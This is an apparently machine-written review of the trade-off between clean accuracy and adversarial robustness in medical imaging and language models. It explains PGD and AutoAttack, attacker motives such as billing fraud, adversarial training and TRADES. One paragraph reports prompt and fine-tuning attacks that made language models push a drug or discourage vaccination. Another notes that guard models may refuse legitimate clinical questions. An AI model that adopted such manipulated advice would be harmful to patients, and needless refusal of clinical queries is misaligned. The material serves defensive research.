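# Trade-offs between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in medical machine-learning models

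## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attacks on medical models

Medical machine-learning models take in a patient's data, such as an X-ray, a heart trace or a clinical note, and return a diagnosis, a risk score or a piece of text. As with other machine-learning models, someone can make the output wrong by deliberately altering the input, often only slightly. A model's clean accuracy is how often it is right on unaltered inputs, and its robust accuracy is how often it is right when someone alters the inputs, within a stated limit, to make it fail. Developers can harden a model against such attacks, but this often lowers its clean accuracy.

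Clean accuracy can be far higher than robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to recognise pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on X-rays from a public dataset. It was right on 94.9% of ordinary films. When they changed the films by at most 0.02 per pixel (about five grey levels out of 255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), accuracy fell to 0%, and the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%. Classifiers for diabetic eye disease and melanoma did just as badly. The researchers judged the changes imperceptible but reported no test with radiologists.

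### How large a change counts as small

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual definition. Take an image x, its correct answer y and a model f. An adversarial perturbation is a set of changes δ, one for each pixel, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, while the distance between x and x + δ is at most ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. What it permits depends on how one measures distance.

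Most imaging studies use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. A standard greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so a limit of ε = 8/255 allows each pixel to change by up to 8 grey levels, or 3.1% of the range. A pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Much of the attacker's power comes from being able to change every pixel by the full 8 levels at once.

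The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the total change rather than the change to each pixel. If every pixel of a 224 × 224 image moves by 8/255, the ℓ2 distance from the original is about 7. With an ℓ2 budget of 7, an attacker could instead change only 49 pixels from black to white, creating a 7 × 7 spot that might pass for a small nodule. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would forbid that. A robust accuracy figure therefore means very little without its norm and ε.

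Attacks with budgets far below 8/255 can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, attacks with a budget of 0.004, about one grey level, cut accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT scans, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI.

The value of ε does not establish whether a radiologist would notice an attack. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, write that attacks "may be imperceptible to radiologists", but Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, could see the noise that a standard attack left on their images, particularly over the lungs and the middle of the chest. Changes to the anatomy are harder to judge. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader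 study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used a generative model to add cancerous-looking tissue to mammograms or remove it, and five breast radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Nobody can try every permitted δ, so testers search for a bad one. They look for the change that makes the model's loss L, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, as large as possible:

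maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that would, and pulls back any that have left their permitted range. Finlayson's study used 20 steps. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one step and so needs less computation. The model's measured robust accuracy is the share of images it still gets right after the attack.

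That figure is only an upper limit, because a search can miss harmful changes that exist. A weak search therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, ran both methods on the same models. Their largest pneumonia classifier got 96.9% of clean X-rays right, 9.4% after the one-step attack and 0.8% after PGD, at a budget that appears to be a single grey level. Either attack was enough to show that this classifier was not robust. On cross-sectional scans of the retina, the same type of network scored 68.7% after one step and 36.1% after PGD, so using only the one-step attack would have nearly doubled the reported robustness.

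Published results sometimes reveal that an attack was weak. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, used a one-step attack on a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.021, then rose to 64.0% at ε = 0.043. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. Both budgets were tested on the same 150 images, so the attack at the larger budget must have missed failures that it found at the smaller one. The 62.0% probably overstates robust accuracy too.

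PGD can also fail because some defenses scramble the gradient it follows without removing the underlying weakness. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that other researchers had quickly broken a series of such defenses. Researchers commonly address this problem with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks, including versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and one attack that needs no gradient. It counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four.

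These tests mostly assume a white-box attacker, who has the model itself. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection. When Finlayson's group computed adversarial changes on a separately trained network of the same design and applied them to the target, accuracy on pneumothorax still dropped to 15.1%.

Even AutoAttack covers only changes within the stated limit. Pal and colleagues set no pixel limit and used an image generator to redraw each film so that the classifier would fail. The redrawn films resembled the originals more closely than the noisy ones did, and the classifiers did little better than chance on them, or worse. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the films in a test with one disease, but for only 73.8% in a test with many diseases. For the remaining quarter of the films in the second test, the clinician also saw something different, so the classifier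 may have been right to change its answer.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Clinicians rarely judge a test by the share of correct answers alone. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so patients with and without the disease count equally as groups, even when the disease is rare. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

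The difference matters most when the disease is rare. The first two rows of the table show hypothetical results for 1,000 people, 20 of them ill, before and after a defense is added. The third row gives real counts from Zhou's mammogram classifier on unaltered images, and the last row shows the counts if all of those mammograms were called negative.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
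|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, before hardening | 18 of 20 (90%) | 931 of 980 (95%) | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| Invented, after hardening | 12 of 20 (60%) | 941 of 980 (96%) | 95.3% | 78.0% |
| Classifier of Zhou and colleagues | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 82.9% | 73.5% |
| "Negative" every time | 0 of 74 (0%) | 364 of 364 (100%) | 83.1% | 50.0% |

In the invented case, missed patients rise from two to eight while overall accuracy improves. The mammogram rows are arguably worse, because a rule that never finds a cancer has slightly higher overall accuracy than a classifier that finds 44.

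The pneumothorax study contains a real example of this. As a control, Finlayson's group pasted a patch from another ordinary X-ray onto each test film. Accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, so the classifier could barely distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Accuracy presumably stayed high because most of the test films showed no pneumothorax. A study that reports only a hardened model's overall accuracy may therefore omit the most important loss in performance.

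### Who would attack, and whether anyone has

Money is the most likely motive for attacking a medical model. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Samuel Finlayson played down the fear that doctors would falsify scans to harm their patients, since anyone who wanted to kill a patient would have easier methods. He was more concerned about billing. If an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only when a classifier labels it suspicious, a dermatologist whose income depends on the number of procedures could alter the photographs. The dermatologist could also pick borderline moles, on which experts already disagree, so that no reviewer could prove wrongdoing. An insurer could likewise alter mildly positive eye scans to avoid paying for surgery.

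More money is at stake in drug trials. If a regulator lets an algorithm measure tumours, a company could add noise to the scans taken after treatment to make its drug look more effective. Researchers have a similar but smaller incentive to alter data so that a model's results look better than they are, which is the subject of *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*. Attackers may also want to change the advice a language model gives. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) tested attacks that made now-superseded OpenAI models recommend a particular drug more often, order needless scans or discourage vaccination.

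An attacker's motive may also be sabotage. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi (2026) lists harming a chosen group of patients, damaging an institution and undermining a rival among an attacker's possible goals, and considers insiders with routine access the most realistic attackers. The paper is about poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, but the same motives apply to attacks that alter the input of a finished model.

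Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in *Science* in March 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care, but they did find plenty of cruder behaviour with the same aim. Providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they gave. Choosing among accurate codes can also change an insurer's decision. The Endocrine Society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers tend to reject claims that list both obesity and metabolic syndrome.

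No solid evidence seems to have overturned the 2019 statement. Abtahi describes the eight scenarios in the 2026 paper as projections, not documented incidents. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack that altered several hundred images over six weeks in the chest X-ray system of an NHS trust in the East of England. The report is unsigned and identifies neither the trust nor the vendor, so readers cannot check it, and it should not count as a documented case. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack of this kind would look like an ordinary wrong answer.

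### Attacks, noise and unfamiliar scanners

Medical images are full of accidental changes: patients move, low-dose scans are grainy, and metal implants leave streaks. Gabriel and Yusuf argue that clinical models may already be at risk in routine use, because scanner calibration and image compression alter pixels by about as much as their attack did. The similar size does not support that conclusion, because an attack changes pixels in a direction chosen to cause errors, while calibration and compression do not.

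A simple calculation shows how much the direction of a change to an image affects a model's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of equal size w. If every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, the effects add up to a change of nwε. If every pixel moves by ε up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √n·wε. For a 224 × 224 image, √n is 224, so the harmful change moves the score 224 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but according to Dong's survey, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed much of their vulnerability to their nearly linear behaviour. The 2019 *Science* article likewise states that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident.

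Accidental changes to images also harm models, but they usually have to be much larger than adversarial ones. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested medical and general models on 40 kinds of blur, noise and scanner artifact, some of them severe enough to spoil the image visibly. On questions about medical images, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 36.1 points from a clean accuracy of 67.0%, while MedGemma, a medical model also from Google, lost 3.1 points. A related problem is distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data met in use, such as images from another hospital's scanner. It can lower accuracy even when every image is of good quality. Papers use "robustness" for accidental changes, distribution shift and attacks alike, but a model that copes well with blur may still have a robust accuracy near zero. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*,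 a 2026 review, sensibly lists variation between scans, distribution shift, corrupted inputs and malicious use as separate things to test.

### Two kinds of defense and what they can cost

In adversarial training, developers alter the inputs at each step to make the model fail, then train it on the altered versions. This puts the maximisation given above inside a minimisation. Input filtering checks, cleans or rejects each input before the model uses it, without changing the model. For language models, the filter is often a guard model, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs.

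Both can harm patients even when nobody is attacking the model. The most obvious harm is the clean-accuracy gap, which is the clean accuracy of the hardened model minus that of a comparable model trained normally. For Rodriguez's largest pneumonia classifier, the gap was −7.0 percentage points, from 96.9% to 89.9%. Other harms are easier to overlook. A model that has learned to ignore small changes may ignore a small tumour. A filter may remove the finding along with the noise. Dong and colleagues consider this risk greater in medical images than in everyday photographs because the diagnostic region is often only a few pixels. A guarded language model may give a poorer answer to a legitimate clinical question, or refuse to answer it. Filters and guard models also increase latency, the time from submitting an input to receiving the answer. In an emergency department, that delay can matter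 as much as a percentage point or two of accuracy.

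## How adversarial training works and why it lowers clean accuracy

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst version of each example that an attacker could make within the perturbation budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one formula, from which most later methods start:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

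Here θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts, and the average is over all training examples. The maximum inside the brackets is the same search that testers run to measure robust accuracy. The minimisation outside it is ordinary training on the inputs that the search finds.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch, often 128 images with their correct labels. The training program first attacks the images while keeping the weights fixed. It changes every pixel by a small random amount and then runs PGD, commonly for ten steps of 2 grey levels each when the budget is 8 grey levels.

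The altered images keep their original labels, so an X-ray that showed pneumonia before the attack is still labeled pneumonia. The program computes the loss on the altered batch, adjusts the weights once to reduce it, discards the altered images and takes the next batch. It cannot reuse old attacks because the worst change to an image depends on the weights, which it has just adjusted.

Most of the computing time goes into the search. A PGD step takes about as much work as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search should make training take roughly eleven times as long. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical slowdown of more than tenfold. *Competition on robust deep learning* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a factor of three to five for a search of only three steps. The measured slowdown also depends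 on the implementation. In *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off between natural accuracy* (Mirsadeghi, 2026), adversarial training took 43.4 hours on average and ordinary training took 10.8.

Developers need the extra computation only during training. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary model of the same size, although it may have to be bigger. Mądry's group found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, because withstanding attacks requires a more complicated boundary between the classes.

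The loss of clean accuracy is permanent. Mirsadeghi measured a fall in average clean accuracy from 60.7% to 53.5% across several networks and photograph datasets, while average robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.4% to 24.7%. Training with a larger perturbation budget makes the loss worse. The competition team tried budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and chose 4/255 because clean accuracy fell faster with 8/255.

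### TRADES and the weight β

Apart from ε, the formula above gives developers no direct control over how much clean accuracy they give up. Zhang and colleagues designed a method called TRADES to provide it. They began by splitting the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of examples that the model gets wrong with no attack at all. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where the answer flips. If a classifier misreads 10 films in 100 and an attacker could flip another 30, its robust error is 40%. The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

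L(f(x), y) + β · maximum of L(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x.

The first term rewards the correct answer on the unaltered image. The second rewards giving the same answer on the altered image x′, whether or not that answer is correct. The weight β sets how much the second term counts. (The original paper writes it as 1/λ.) Zhang's group varied it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of about 8/255:

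| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, the model gains less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point and lowers clean accuracy by two. The trade-off also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7%.

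A toy problem in the same paper shows the effect of a very large β. Cases lie along a line divided into stripes of width ε, alternately negative and positive. A rule that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can flip every answer, so its robust error is 100%. A rule that labels every case positive has an error of 50% with or without an attack. As β grows, TRADES moves from the first rule towards the second. This lowers the robust error, but a test that gives everyone the same result has no clinical use.

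### An example in which the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a more natural example than the artificial stripes, in which no training method can avoid the trade-off. Every case has a correct label y, which is +1 or −1. The model's inputs are one strong feature, which equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest, and many weak features, say 10,000, each with mean 0.03·y and variance 1. In medical terms, +1 could mean ill and −1 healthy. The strong feature could then be a visible shadow on the lung, and the weak features could be pixels that are very slightly brighter in ill patients.

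The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03·y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. An ordinary model will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06, which is tiny next to the natural spread of 1, can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, its mean for the opposite class. The average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst and keeps its sign.

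| Shift allowed in each feature | Averaging the weak features | Using the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

With a budget of 0.06, a robust model has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. With a budget of 0.01, averaging would still work better, so overestimating the attacker's budget can lower accuracy unnecessarily.

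No combination of the two kinds of feature avoids this problem. Tsipras's group proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy in this example is at least 1 − e, its robust accuracy is at most 19e. A model with 99% clean accuracy can therefore reach at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can reach at most 76%. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an ill patient whose strong feature is right, that patient looks to the model just like an unattacked healthy patient whose strong feature is wrong. The model must give both patients the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Patients whose strong feature is right make up 95% of attacked cases, and those whose strong feature is wrong make up 5% of unattacked ones. The ratio is 19 to 1, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

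More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a model that knows the distribution perfectly.

### Non-robust features in real images

Whether this example matters in practice depends on whether real images contain anything like the weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

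average of y·f(x) > 0,

and it is robustly useful if this still holds after the attacker has done the worst to every image:

average of [ minimum of y·f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ] > 0.

A non-robust feature passes the first test, usefulness, but fails the second. Each weak feature in the example above scores 0.03 on the first and −0.03 on the second. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so the model learns both robust and non-robust ones. Adversarial training penalises the non-robust features, so the model loses whatever they contributed to clean accuracy.

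To show that such features exist, Ilyas's group chose a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training photograph. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then gave it the new label. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network only on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

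Some of that score may have come from visible features, which the alterations could have strengthened slightly. A second version of the experiment rules this out. It assigned the images in each class the label of one fixed other class, so a network that learned the visible shapes would have been wrong on almost every test photograph. The network still scored 43.7%. Researchers have since found non-robust features in medical images too.

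However, the experiment shows only that non-robust features are useful by themselves. A robust model loses accuracy only if those features add information that robust features lack. They do in Tsipras's example, because the strong feature alone can never give more than 95% accuracy. In photographs, they might largely duplicate the information in visible shapes. Ilyas and colleagues accept this possibility and describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but only robust training finds it.

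Other researchers doubt that non-robust features explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really features, since a model should be able to learn good general representations from features that are truly useful. The distinction between features and bugs matters because removing a useful feature may lower clean accuracy, but there is no obvious reason why repairing a blind spot should.

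### Too little data and too much smoothing

A hardened model may also lose accuracy because it had too few examples to learn from. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that form overlapping bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. They set the overlap so that one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Robust learning against an attacker with a fixed ℓ∞ budget then needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the algorithm. For a 224 × 224 image, √d is again 224.

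The result depends on the kind of data. When every feature is either −1 or +1, rounding each input to the nearer value removes the extra need for data, which may be why models do so well on the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST. Medical scans have many shades of grey, so they probably offer no such shortcut, and photographs do not seem to either. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted almost all the attacked training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in generalising to new images, and stresses the amount of training data.

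When Tsipras and colleagues trained models on only a few examples, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy because the altered images acted as extra training data. The benefit was clearest on MNIST and weaker on photographs. As the training set grew, ordinary models became more accurate on clean images than adversarially trained ones. A hospital with a small dataset may therefore see a smaller clean-accuracy gap than the benchmarks suggest, because its ordinary model has too little data to be very accurate.

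Excessive smoothing is another possible cause. Adversarial training flattens the loss surface around each training image, so that small changes to the image barely change the output. Some flattening is the purpose of the method, but too much also blurs real differences between classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how much a network's output can change per unit of change in the image. On a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, raising β in TRADES from 3 to 6 halved this figure. Clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 88.9%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 82%. With a small network on MNIST, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 97.5% and robust accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

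### Is the trade-off inherent?

Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is not inherent in standard image datasets. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, an attacker who can change each image by less than r can never make two of them identical. They proved that a classifier that assigns each image to the nearer class then has perfect clean and robust accuracy. In the four standard datasets they tested, the classes were far enough apart. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differs by 54 grey levels (0.212 on a scale of 0 to 1) in at least one pixel, while an attacker with the usual budget can close a gap of at most 16. In the dataset with the tightest spacing, which contains photographs of house numbers, the distance was still three times the budget after they removed three faulty images.

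The proof is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence about real images. The theorem requires all possible images of the two classes to be far enough apart, and Yang's group could measure only those in the datasets. In a sample of 50,000 cases from Tsipras's example distribution, any two will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features because of noise. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can make two cases identical only if they are within 0.12 of each other. The sample would therefore pass Yang's test easily, yet no classifier for that distribution can be both accurate and robust. Yang's group points out that the full distribution is not separated, but nobody could tell this from the distances in a sample.

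Their training results are more persuasive. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. The ordinary network scored 100% and 93.8%. Almost all of the lost accuracy was on new images, which suggests that the adversarially trained network had memorised its training set. The researchers then added dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training. On the house numbers, dropout raised one version of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% clean accuracy and from 54.4% to 62.4% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 4.0 points below an ordinary network's when neither used dropout, and 2.6 points below when both did. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank only from 8.3 points to 7.4.

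Later methods have also improved both clean and robust accuracy, which shows that older methods lost more accuracy than necessary. In Zhang's comparison, Mądry's original method gave 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), which mixes clean images with attacks of several sizes during training, reports 94.2% and 48.3% at the same budget. If the attacks were about equally strong, the newer method gained about seven points of clean accuracy without losing robustness. Mirsadeghi gained 2.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.7 of robust accuracy just by training on the images the network was least certain about.

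Researchers have not settled whether adversarial training must lower clean accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still explains the trade-off with the work of Tsipras and Ilyas. *Robust Alignment* (2026) states that adversarial training always lowers clean accuracy, but it also cites theoretical work that questions whether this is unavoidable, and it aims to raise clean accuracy and robustness together. The theoretical results on both sides are compatible, since some data distributions force a trade-off and others do not. It remains an open question which kind of distribution a given set of images has. The answer depends on whether the fragile patterns in the images carry information about the correct answer that the sturdy ones lack.

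Researchers could investigate the cause of the trade-off by training ordinary and adversarially trained models of the same design on increasingly large datasets. Both models must get the same additional data, because the ordinary one improves too. If the gap in clean accuracy shrinks towards zero, current methods and limited data cause the trade-off. If the gap levels off, the trade-off probably comes from the images themselves.

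Comparing models with radiologists is another way to test whether accuracy and robustness are compatible on a task. If radiologists match the best ordinary model and small pixel changes do not sway them, the two are compatible, because the radiologists have both. If the ordinary model outperforms every radiologist, some of its advantage may come from patterns that people cannot see and that a robust model could not use. Tsipras's group raises the same possibility for benchmarks on which models outperform people.

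Medical tasks also fit Yang's assumptions less well than photographs do. The theorem applies only when classes never overlap, and Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks contain few ambiguous images. In medicine, there is no sharp line between early disease and normal anatomy, and experts disagree about borderline moles. Part of the trade-off may therefore remain in medical models even if researchers eliminate it for photographs.

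### How large the gap is on standard benchmarks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), published in July, is the broadest current measurement of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. It covers all 186 adversarially trained models on four lists of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. Papers on such models usually report clean and robust accuracy but omit the same network's accuracy after normal training, so readers cannot tell how much clean accuracy was lost.

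Bunzel compared each model with several references. The mean gaps from the best ordinary model on each dataset are 7.7 to 29.5 points, but they reflect differences in network design as well as the effect of hardening. The more useful comparison pairs each hardened model with a normally trained one of the same architecture, using published accuracy figures. For 94 of the 184 matched models, no such figure existed, so Bunzel used a related network as a proxy. The last column below excludes these 94 models. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

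| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |

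The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust model on that list has a clean accuracy of 75.1%, which the paper puts 20.2 points below its proxy. The proxy must then have scored 95.3%, which is the proxy network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A comparable ordinary network scores 80.8% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point estimate avoids this apparent mistake but is based on only ten models.

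Other choices make the gap look smaller than it is. A much smaller network often serves as the proxy for a very large one, and it is probably less accurate than the large network would be after normal training. About a quarter of the hardened models on the two CIFAR lists with the 8/255 budget used extra training data. Many of the ImageNet reference figures come from older training recipes, although better ones exist.

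Very few hardened models have higher clean accuracy than their reference models. Bunzel counts two, one ahead by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and one by 0.39 on ImageNet, but the paper also mentions a third, on CIFAR-10, that is ahead by 0.17. Both CIFAR-10 models were compared with proxies, so only the ImageNet model beat a normally trained network of its own design.

The gap in clean accuracy between hardened and ordinary models had been narrowing up to 2024, the date of the newest model in the collection. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new hardened models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while that of the best ordinary model rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, both far higher than early methods achieved, but its clean accuracy was still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

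## Why a hardened model can miss small real findings

A hardened model can keep its clean accuracy and still stop responding to small changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested classifiers that all labelled 99% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly. When the researchers altered a digit just enough for people to read it as a different one, the hardened classifiers usually still gave the original label, and did so more often than an ordinary classifier. This failure to respond to a meaningful change is called excessive invariance. A medical equivalent would be an X-ray model that gives the same result before and after a small nodule appears.

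### Two opposite errors

Write f(x) for the model's answer and O(x) for the correct one, which in practice is the answer people agree on. Start from an image x that the model gets right, and let x* be an altered version within the budget ε. The model can then fail in two ways:

- sensitivity error: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although the correct answer is still O(x)
- invariance error: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x)

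Robust accuracy, as researchers usually measure it, penalises a model for changing its answer when the input changes by ε or less. This assumes that no change that small can alter the correct answer. Where the assumption fails, the model gets credit for invariance errors, in which it keeps its answer even though the correct one has changed.

The chest film from the first section shows why there may be no budget that avoids both errors. Its nodule-like white spot had an ℓ2 distance of 7. Faint noise that moves every pixel by 9 grey levels has a distance of 7.9, although it reflects no change in the patient's health. To guarantee that the model withstands the noise, developers need a budget of at least 7.9, but a model that is robust at that budget must also give the same output with or without the spot. With a budget below 7, the model can respond to the spot, but it isn't guaranteed to withstand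 the noise.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that avoids this problem is as hard as solving the diagnostic task itself. Under such a measure, two images with the same correct answer would always be closer together than two images with different answers. Anyone could then diagnose a new image perfectly by copying the answer of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### The experiment with relabelled digits

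The researchers chose MNIST because it was then the only image task on which models could withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. With ε = 0.4, or 102 grey levels, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the handmade ones.

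The table shows how often each model's label matched the label people gave, counting only images whose digit had been changed automatically. Binary-ABS is a defense that first turns every pixel black or white.

| Model | Untouched digits | Digit changed, ε = 0.3 | Digit changed, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 0% | 8% |

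Each figure for changed digits comes from a few dozen images at most, but the differences are large. The ordinary network also did badly, so hardening worsened an existing weakness.

Another defense came with a proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could move the model away from the correct label. On the 100 automatically altered images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the wrong answer wherever a permitted change turns one digit into another.

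A budget of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255, but the problem also appeared at smaller budgets in the digit experiments. Networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were also worse than the ordinary network at noticing the changed digits, although those changes were several times larger than anything in their training. The excessive invariance therefore extended beyond the training budget, even though robustness mostly ends there.

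None of this lowered clean accuracy. According to the paper, this is because the makers of MNIST centred and straightened the digits, so ambiguous shapes between a 3 and an 8 rarely occur in it. A model can therefore classify the digits accurately using crude patterns. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and remains useful after a change of 0.4, but it does not define an 8. A medical test set of healthy people and patients with advanced disease could hide the same fault, because it would contain few of the early cases on which the model fails. This is an inference from digits, and the study did not test it on patients.

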